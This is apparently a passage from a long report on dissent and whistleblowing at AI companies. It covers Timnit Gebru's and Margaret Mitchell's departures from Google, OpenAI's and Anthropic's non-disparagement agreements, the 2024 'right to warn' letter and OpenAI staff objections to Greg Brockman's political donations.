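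The point about energy has some merit. The figure of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide comes from an unusual procedure in which a computer searches through many possible designs for a model. The same study estimated that training BERT once emitted 1,438 pounds (about 650 kilograms), less than one four-hundredth as much. A reader who remembered only the larger figure would badly overestimate the emissions from training an ordinary model at the time. However, the published paper does include the smaller case, comparing the energy used to train BERT to that of a flight across America.

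But the draft did address the kind of research Dean had in mind. Bender gave a copy to a reporter, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that it mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, and argued that these had not gone far enough. The draft cited 128 works, and Bender said she was "very open" to adding more. As Simonite points out, AI researchers know that authors usually respond to complaints about citations by revising the paper.

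The conference's reviewers accepted *Stochastic Parrots*, which shows that it met the field's standard but not that its arguments are sound. Goldberg (January 2021) criticized the final version in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* and predicted that the controversy would make the paper very widely read.

Dean's other objections were procedural. If he was right about the dates, the paper broke the two-week rule, but Google may not have usually enforced it. Gebru's team said that the company applied its review policy "unevenly", according to The Verge Today (2020). Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". One researcher's experience and a statement by Gebru's own team can't establish how consistently Google enforced its rules. Google could have clarified this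 by publishing how many other papers had arrived late and what happened to them.

Concern for the science doesn't easily explain why Kacholia offered the option of removing the Google employees' names, since the paper would still have reached the public with all the faults Dean saw in it. The offer makes more sense if managers were worried about what Google would appear to endorse. A company can reasonably refuse to put its name to work it considers poor, but it is then protecting its reputation as well as the quality of research.

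The published paper largely meets that demand. It lists four authors, none with a Google affiliation. Gebru gave her affiliation as Black in AI, a network she had co-founded. Mitchell, whom Google still employed when the final version came out, appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) also credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. She had earlier asked reporters not to name the Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions.

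### The message to Brain Women and Allies

Gebru sent her message to Brain Women and Allies, a mailing list for women in Google Brain, the AI laboratory that housed the Ethical AI team, and for colleagues who supported them. Dean said that hundreds of employees had received it. The list was semi-private, but someone passed the message to Platformer, which published it in full after Gebru had lost access to her account.

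The list had once been fairly useful to Gebru. In late 2018, two months after she joined Google, she used it to complain about "toxic men" and the shortage of women in senior posts. Dean and a personnel officer called her in. She and Mitchell then told Dean about unequal treatment in promotions, and Google promoted Gebru, although she doubted Dean's explanation of why it hadn't ranked her higher before. By December 2020 she had lost faith in the list. She wrote that she had stopped posting there after colleagues harassed her over her posts, and that it then "started being moderated". She didn't say whether the moderation was related to Google's 2019 forum rules.

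Much of the message is about diversity. Gebru wrote that women made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year. She added that Bengio had reached 39% without any incentive to do so, and that leaders faced no consequences for missing their targets. She told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn’t make a difference", referring to internal appeals for better treatment. She suggested that they focus on holding leaders accountable and consider "what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside". Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of Congress, which she believed had started forcing technology companies to report their diversity figures.

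She also described the order to retract a paper but did not give its title or subject. She said she had learned of the objections only through a confidential document and that managers had ignored her questions. She called this the silencing of "marginalized voices".

Dean described the message as telling staff "to stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and asked them not to stop. Gebru's request was narrower. She wanted colleagues to pursue the same goals in a way she thought might work. But she did dismiss mentoring schemes, diversity targets and further discussion as pointless, so a reader could have taken her to mean that staff should drop them.

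Kacholia said "certain aspects" of the message were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager, but she didn't specify them in the published part of her email. She could have meant the attack on diversity programmes, the suggestion of outside pressure, the disclosure of a confidential personnel matter or the tone. A charge this vague is hard to answer, and other staff can't tell from it what they may safely write. Gebru's rank made her more vulnerable, because companies expect managers to support company policy in front of junior staff and because US labour law protects managers less when they protest.

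Google told Simonite that managers had explained so little to Gebru partly because they feared she would spread their feedback around the company. She then did so in a message that complained about their secrecy, among other things, so the secrecy probably helped provoke it.

Some colleagues had found Gebru difficult for other reasons. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and described an argument in summer 2020 on a mailing list about new research. After a man wrote enthusiastically about a new text generator, Gebru drew attention to a warning that such systems can produce racist and sexist language. When others replied to him without mentioning her comment, she rebuked them for ignoring her. The researcher thought that arguments like this made some people avoid her or certain technical subjects. Gebru agreed that the argument became heated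 but said it had forced people to notice how Google treated her and other women. Both could be right, since an open argument on a staff list can draw attention to a problem and also discourage onlookers from speaking up.

### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's removal, Reuters journalists Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reported that Google had tightened its control over research that year. Insurance Journal reprinted their article as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

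Google staff ordinarily reviewed papers before publication for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. The new procedure, which three employees said had started in June 2020, added another round of review and asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing a sensitive topic. The list had dozens of topics, including the oil industry, China, Israel, Covid-19, religion, self-driving vehicles and the classification of people by race or gender. It also included bias in Google's own services, which nearly describes the Ethical AI team's purpose.

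Google's internal page on the policy explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That is plausible for a company of its size, and a lawyer's advice at the start of a project could save a researcher months. But public relations staff have a different job from scientific reviewers, and the report describes papers that changed after officials intervened:

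- A senior manager told the authors of a study of recommendation software, the kind that chooses what YouTube shows people, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding the real challenges. The draft had warned that such software could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published paper said that it could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed all references to Google products.
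- A paper on understanding foreign languages softened a remark about mistakes made by Google Translate, after reviewers asked for a change.
- Researchers who showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel, exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers. They took out a discussion of how this might break copyright and European privacy law.

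The first change is the most serious. Recommendation software may be capable of both good and harm, but the published passage described only the good and omitted the harm described in the draft. In the Harry Potter case, the main finding remained. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in a long internal email about lawyers' changes to what appears to be the same paper, comparing the changes to "Big Brother stepping in".

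Mitchell was one of four staff researchers who told Reuters that Google was beginning to interfere with important studies of harm. She said that if researchers were kept from publishing for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "we’re getting into a serious problem of censorship".

Reuters could not find out whether *Stochastic Parrots* went through this procedure, so it is unclear whether the policy stopped it. Google had already treated fairness research with extra caution for years. Its first paper on the subject waited months while managers debated whether to discuss discrimination by computers at all. When Mitchell wrote about software that detects smiles, a subject she had chosen partly because it was cheerful, she had several meetings with lawyers about how to discuss gender and race. *Stochastic Parrots* was about the technology behind search, and one employee who knew the review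 process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising.

### Mitchell's suspension and dismissal

Mitchell stayed at Google after Gebru's removal and criticised it openly. In January 2021 she mocked the company's response to the affair in a tweet. That response had included a meeting between Pichai and leaders of historically Black colleges.

That month Google cut off Mitchell's access to its network. According to Fortune (2021), Gebru announced this on Twitter, writing that Mitchell was "not fired yet" but that the company had told her to expect a lockout of at least a few days. Google said Mitchell had triggered an internal security system. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she had written a script to retrieve notes she had kept in her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. A source quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI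 ethics leader* (2021) described a wider search of company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims.

The lockout lasted until 19 February, when Google dismissed Mitchell. In a statement, Google cited several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration" (unauthorized removal) of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about "race and gender equity". Google's research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, and a company lawyer told her team about the dismissal at a hastily called meeting and gave little explanation, according to a person who spoke to Dave and Dastin. Alex Hanna, a member of the team, accused Google of running a "smear campaign" against both women.

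The two accounts could describe the same files. Notes about discrimination at work would name colleagues and might contain private information about them, and an employee who expected a legal dispute would have good reason to copy them. Google hasn't published a list of what Mitchell took, so outsiders can't tell whether the files went beyond her own notes. Even if the security charge is accurate, it may have been a pretext for firing her, but no public record shows how Google treated less critical employees who copied files. Google made a similar charge against the four activists it fired in 2019, which suggests that collecting documents is a particularly dangerous form of dissent there, whatever the motive for punishing it.

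### Protest, resignations and new rules

By 4 December 2020, two days after Gebru's removal, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest. By 15 December, 4,300 people outside the company and more than 2,600 employees had signed, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The signatories wanted Google to strengthen its commitment to research integrity and support ethics research in line with its AI Principles, Fortune (2020) reported.

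In a note to Pichai, Gebru's former team demanded an apology and her reinstatement. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reports that the team also wanted Kacholia removed from its chain of command. Pichai promised a review of the events, according to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*.

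A few people resigned, including David Baker, an engineering director who left after 16 years, and Bengio, who left after 14 years and joined Apple. AI News (2021) reported that another employee, Vinesh Kannan, quit because Google had crossed a "personal red line" that he had written down. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to explain away each new disappointment, though few employees can afford to quit over one.

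Google also faced pressure from outside. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai, the fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, an academic in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Mitchell had warned executives of a reaction like this and told them that publishing the paper would support the argument that Google could police itself.

Google finished its inquiry in February 2021 and announced changes on the day it fired Mitchell, but it did not release the findings. It said it would count progress on diversity in executives' performance reviews and, according to NDTV, hire more personnel staff. It also changed how it handled certain employees' departures. Dean apologised for not treating the situation "with more sensitivity", without saying the decision was wrong.

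Google promised firmer guidance on its "goals and priorities" for research. A Google source said that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other specialists. The company had moved closer to Gebru's position on accountability for diversity, the main complaint in her message to the list, but further from it on publication. She had asked who reviewed papers and how, and Google responded by involving more reviewers.

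The company also put Marian Croak, a Black engineering executive who had shown an interest in *Stochastic Parrots* before the dispute, in charge of a new centre that combined its responsible AI teams. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* notes that Google appointed her shortly before it dismissed Mitchell. Google said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. But the Ethical AI team, which had been less closely tied to the business than the others, lost its separate place in the organisation, both its leaders and the manager who had protected it.

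On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her removal, Gebru launched the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), which is free of corporate control and studies AI's effects on marginalised groups. Hanna and another Google employee, Dylan Baker, later joined her there. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. In September 2026 Gebru was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award. These careers show that prominent critics can continue their work after leaving, but they could no longer influence Google's products from inside, as the team had when a quiet conversation with an engineer helped to stop Gmail from assuming that engineers were men.

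### A paper, a manager's conduct or the treatment of minority staff

The paper clearly started the dispute. Kacholia's order came before both the ultimatum and the message to the list, and without it Gebru would have had no reason to send either that week. It is much less clear why Google gave the order. The missing citations are a weak explanation, for the reasons above. Commercial sensitivity fits the involvement of product leaders. Simonite reports a third theory, that other responsible AI groups with closer ties to the product teams felt Gebru was intruding on their work. He could not establish who made the decision.

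Gebru's conduct explains the timing of her removal, as Google said. A company might lose patience with a manager who, on the same day, sets an ultimatum and tells hundreds of colleagues that its programmes are worthless. Impatience with her could explain the order to withdraw the paper only if managers were already tired of her. Her earlier clashes make that possible, but nobody has shown that they influenced the order.

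Discrimination is the hardest of the three to judge. Gebru and Mitchell had been complaining about the treatment of women and minorities for two years, so they did not invent the grievance after the paper ran into trouble. That history also explains why Gebru took the order as an insult to her standing as well as to her research. Google's later promises on diversity suggest that it thought some of the criticism was fair. But to show that race or sex affected the decision, one would need to know how Google treated white or male researchers who submitted papers late, challenged reviewers or sent angry messages to staff lists. Other Google researchers told Simonite that authors could usually work through managers' objections. Gebru got little chance to do so, which is consistent with discrimination but also with a manager's dislike of a persistent critic.

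## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 call for a right to warn

Gebru and Mitchell went on criticising Google after they lost their jobs there. People who left OpenAI before May 2024 took a much bigger financial risk by criticising the company. OpenAI asked them to promise never to disparage it, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed the agreement on the news site Vox on 17 May 2024, and Vox published the documents five days later.

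### The exit contract

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which work much like shares. Under the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), which handled this equity, a quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to sue over past events. If they didn't, the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones, which technology workers usually assume are theirs to keep.

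The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent out began with a letter stating the 60-day rule, followed by a contract headed "General Release". These clauses mattered most to a potential critic:

| Section | What the signer accepted |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The only payment for signing is the equity the signer has already earned. |
| 5–7 | The signer gives up every legal claim against OpenAI that the law allows people to waive, including claims about retaliation. They may still report to a government agency, but they waive any money that results. |
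| 10 | The signer keeps the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family, and is liable if one of them talks. |
| 11 | If OpenAI proves a breach, it can take back the equity and recover its legal fees. |
| 12 | The signer keeps OpenAI's private information confidential, including its policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". |
| 14 | The signer makes no disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone. There is no end date. |
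| 20 | Disputes go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. |
| 24 | The contract is void unless the employee signs within seven days. |

The promise in section 14 covers true statements as well as false ones, and OpenAI made no matching promise about former employees. It applies only when someone speaks "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a former employee might have argued that sober technical criticism didn't count. But they would have had to argue this before an arbitrator, with their equity at stake, and pay OpenAI's legal fees if they lost.

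Section 10 made former employees' silence hard to notice, because those who obeyed it could not tell a reporter, or a colleague thinking of resigning, why they were silent. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from 30 May 2024, many current employees did not know the agreements existed.

The Aestas rule required people to release their legal claims and did not mention disparagement. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI add other promises. A release on its own has a reasonable purpose because it lets both sides settle their disputes when they part, whereas a lifelong ban on criticism doesn't settle any dispute.

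OpenAI also gave people much less time than the 60 days in the Aestas agreement. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". The representative added that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

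Most people gave in, Vox reports. One hired a lawyer instead, and OpenAI made a different threat, telling him that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their units into cash. The Aestas agreement let the company's manager decide who could sell. OpenAI could therefore have left him unable to sell his units, possibly for years, while truthfully saying that it had never taken anyone's equity.

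The Aestas agreement contained another threat to critics. It allowed the company to cancel people's vested equity if it removed them from membership, but only on certain grounds, whereas Vox reported that OpenAI could do this to any employee it fired. One of the grounds was a good-faith judgment that keeping the person would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, and OpenAI could probably have argued that about a prominent critic.

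### What refusal cost Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement.

*OpenAI Exodus*, a blogger's round-up of that spring's departures, reports Kokotajlo's estimate that the equity he gave up made up at least roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He said the equity was hard to value and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

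He kept the right to express opinions, but he still could not reveal OpenAI's secrets because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined. The engineer in the earlier worked example had only a 10% chance of losing her job if she spoke up, whereas someone who refused OpenAI's exit contract expected to lose the money for certain, even if they never found anything they wanted to say.

Kokotajlo may have lost nothing, because OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, but he had to decide whether to sign before it made that promise. If he left in mid-April, the 60-day deadline had not passed when Vox published its first report, so OpenAI could have been telling the truth when it said it had never cancelled any units.

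Other former employees' behaviour is consistent with the contract having kept people quiet, though it doesn't prove that it did. William Saunders, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. He signed a public letter about AI risk in June, after OpenAI had started releasing former staff from the contract. But the contract did not bind everyone who left. Cullen O'Keefe said he had no non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a 2024 forum post.

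### How OpenAI reversed the policy

After Piper's report appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on X the next day. He confirmed that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but said the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it that should never have been there. He wrote that he hadn't known about it and should have.

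Vox's sources said the news caused a "firestorm" among current staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that employees had been raising concerns since the story broke. On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from theirs, unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return. On 23 May it told former employees in writing that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed.

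Some people doubted that everyone had received this message. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out how few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. It invited people who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so in a comment, so that readers could draw conclusions about those who stayed silent. Silence would have been weak evidence, because many people have other reasons not to comment on a forum.

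OpenAI gave way within a week, much faster than Google dropped Project Maven. One likely reason is that the threat affected every employee's pay, including those with no worries about AI, since almost all of them would leave one day. OpenAI also gave up little if it had never meant to cancel any units. The episode is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's staff could defend their own terms of employment, but weaker evidence that they could change how the company built AI.

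### What the executives had known

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

The signatures make the executives' surprise harder to accept. Kwon's name is on the exit letter as general counsel, not far below the sentence about the 60-day rule. The release has a signature line for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman signed the Aestas agreement three times in April 2023. Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman did know.

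Altman's signatures prove that he approved the terms and could have read them, but not that he did, because the rule about releases is on page 51 of a dense legal document and chief executives sign many papers that their lawyers prepare. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence that he read what he signed, since the letter is short and legal documents were his job. Some lower-level staff certainly knew about the terms, because they wrote the emails warning people about their equity. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Kwon said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused.

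OpenAI was also vague about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That addressed people who had joined a rival, but not people who had refused to sign.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. This became public in the summer of 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, raised the subject.

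Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, was one of the people who had signed. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he wrote that he had received cash for signing and had no equity for the company to threaten. He said that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered walking away. Anthropic released him when he asked.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied for the company that it had never tied these agreements to vested equity. It had, however, included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said Anthropic had since recognised that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such terms was now free to disclose that they had.

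Habryka thought this reply made the old contracts sound merely ambiguous about secrecy. He said the ones he had seen clearly forbade people to mention them. McCandlish replied again, saying that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that the company would continue to honour its obligations, for example under mutual agreements (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*).

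Anthropic's contracts concealed criticism just as OpenAI's did, but the pressure to sign was much weaker. Nanda could have refused the cash and been no worse off, while an OpenAI employee who refused expected to lose years of pay. Still, Anthropic started fixing its contracts only after the OpenAI scandal, and disclosed the old terms publicly only after others had raised them.

### Jan Leike's resignation

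Jan Leike posted "I resigned" two days before Vox's first report. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. When OpenAI created the team in July 2023, it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. Sutskever resigned the same week as Leike and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

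On 17 May Leike explained himself on X, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He thought the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. He could hardly have written this under section 14 without risking his equity, so he either hadn't signed or accepted the risk.

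Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer post, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that the company had raised awareness of the risks of AGI and laid the foundations for releasing powerful systems safely. They did not say how much computing power the Superalignment team had received. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had turned down the team's repeated requests for more and that its share never came close to a fifth.

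Other employees made a similar complaint about priorities. In his letter to Altman, Grassley cited a Washington Post article in which staff said that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests for GPT-4o to meet a self-imposed launch date. The tests were meant to show whether the model, which launched in the week Leike resigned, could cause catastrophic harm.

Leike and his managers may have agreed about the facts, since a company can spend heavily on making its current products safe and still give too little to research on systems that don't exist yet. Leike moved to Anthropic before the end of the month to continue that research.

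### Three dissolved teams

OpenAI confirmed in May 2024 that it had disbanded the Superalignment team. Several members had already left, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in April over an alleged leak. The company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took charge of research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He left for Anthropic in August.

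The next team to disband was AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and announced that most of the team would move to other groups. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left partly to publish more freely.

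OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam a month earlier to help staff and the public understand its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It disbanded that team too in February 2026, moving the handful of members to other groups and giving Achiam the title of chief futurist. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation.

A good argument for spreading safety staff around a company is that researchers who sit with the people building a model can spot problems early, when they are easier to fix. A separate team may find out too late, and everyone else may decide that safety is that team's problem. Altman made a version of this argument in August 2024, when he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least a fifth of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company".

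But the original promise was about controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Company-wide "safety" could include teaching a chatbot not to swear, so OpenAI could keep the new promise while cutting the research that Leike cared about. Dispersing a team also removes the senior person responsible for raising its concerns with executives. To judge whether the work survived, outsiders would need to know how many people and how much computing power it had before and after each change. Reorganisations are common at fast-growing companies, so the loss of three teams in 21 months doesn't by itself show that OpenAI cared less about the problem.

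### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems but have to tell governments very little of it, and that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable until governments can oversee them effectively. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help enough, because those laws focus on illegal acts and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

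They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public and with these bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
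4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Seven of the 13 signers gave their names. Five of these had left OpenAI and one, Ramana Kumar, had left Google DeepMind. The seventh, Nanda, by then worked at Google DeepMind and was the only named signer still employed at a leading AI company. He was also still bound by his secret agreement with Anthropic. The six anonymous signers were two former and four current OpenAI employees, so no current OpenAI employee signed by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

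The group gave few examples of the dangers it had in mind. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that the signers' contracts might explain why they said so little. If so, the confidentiality agreements would be the reason, since OpenAI had already dropped the ban on criticism.

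Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, credited the company for dropping it. But in Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, he warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something.

The fourth principle was the most controversial. Achiam, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, objected on X that it would let staff reveal confidential information whenever they thought it was right, and that such leaks could themselves be dangerous. He thought a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought the researchers might go public later.

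The signers had anticipated some of this, accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one existed. They didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If the employee decides, the company has little protection against that employee's poor judgment, but the principle is almost worthless if the company decides. An independent body could decide, but it would need to see the confidential information.

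Achiam's worry that researchers would be excluded from meetings is plausible, and those who were excluded would find it harder to warn anyone. But product teams could exclude critics for the same reason under any whistleblower law, and few people would consider that a good argument against such laws.

### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI staff thought the company's contracts broke the law. Whistleblowers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2024 (The Washington Post, *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). On 1 July, "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to act quickly, in a letter sent on their behalf (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*).

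One allegation was that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). The SEC pays rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties. Without the prospect of a reward, someone who may never work in the industry again has less reason to come forward.

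The exit contract gives this allegation some support. In section 5, signers kept the right to report to any agency but gave up "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. Section 20 has a narrower waiver that covers only money from OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that neither waiver applied to SEC rewards, because they come from a government fund and the agency brings its cases on the public's behalf. A departing employee with seven days to sign might not have noticed the difference between these rewards and the money being waived.

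Grassley also asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had let them. The exit contract didn't require employees to get permission before talking to an agency, so if OpenAI had such a rule, it was probably in another contract.

In response to the complaint, OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had replied to them, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No public ruling has settled whether the contracts were illegal.

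### What OpenAI's rules provide now

OpenAI says its standard exit contracts no longer include a non-disparagement clause. Its Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 covers people who report problems while they work there. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any leading AI company. AIWI had evaluated an earlier version and sent OpenAI its criticisms. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that Anthropic had taken similar steps first and that new laws in California and the EU specifically require protection for AI whistleblowers.

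The policy goes some way towards what the 2024 letter asked for:

| What the letter asked for | OpenAI's position by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No bans on criticism and no threat to vested pay | Mostly accepted in May 2024. Mutual agreements remain, and OpenAI's May statements made no clear promise about access to tender offers. |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | Partly accepted. Staff can use an anonymous line, and Compliance may pass a safety concern to a board committee. They may also contact regulators directly. The policy names no independent expert body. |
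| Freedom to raise concerns with the public | Not promised in general. OpenAI encourages debate inside the company and treats media leaks as misconduct. |
| No retaliation for revealing confidential information as a last resort | Refused, except where the law protects the disclosure. |

OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify anyone who reports anonymously. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For some kinds of complaint, it may contact the person 30 to 45 days after the investigation to ask whether anyone has retaliated. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, which were the subject of the 2024 letter.

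Former employees must still keep trade secrets confidential, according to OpenAI (2026). A former researcher can now say that OpenAI is reckless, but may be unable to publish the test results needed to support the criticism.

The policy defines retaliation broadly, including isolating someone or singling them out because they raised a concern, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs to be able to criticise bad work by someone who has also complained, but a manager who wanted to punish a critic could use the exclusion as an excuse.

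## OpenAI staff against their company's political spending in 2026

In 2026, some OpenAI employees objected to political donations by the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state regulation of AI, and planned to give the same again. In June, after staff complained, Brockman told them he had no plans to give more.

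### What Leading the Future does

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million to spend, and its backers included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). It supports candidates of both parties who want one national approach to AI regulation, but its advertisements need not mention AI. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) traces this method to the cryptocurrency industry, which did well in the 2024 elections by talking about whatever mattered to voters.

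A single national law would spare companies from following dozens of different state laws. But Congress hadn't passed one, so blocking state laws would leave AI companies with few rules written specifically for them. A researcher who wanted binding safety rules could therefore prefer a national law and still oppose Leading the Future. The group says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

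### How much Brockman gave

News reports put Brockman's support for Leading the Future at either $25 million or $50 million. The group said he and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but they paid only the first half. Federal records show that each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. In February 2026, the group said the second half would come by the end of March, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it hadn't come by the end of June.

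The couple also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Donald Trump. Their gifts to the two groups that year totaled $50 million, so the figures are easy to confuse.

Leading the Future had raised $75.8 million by the end of June, about a third of it from the Brockmans.

### Why safety staff objected

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. He narrowly lost, although groups that favour such laws spent more than $19 million supporting him.

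Some of OpenAI's researchers study the dangers that laws like this are meant to reduce. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable.

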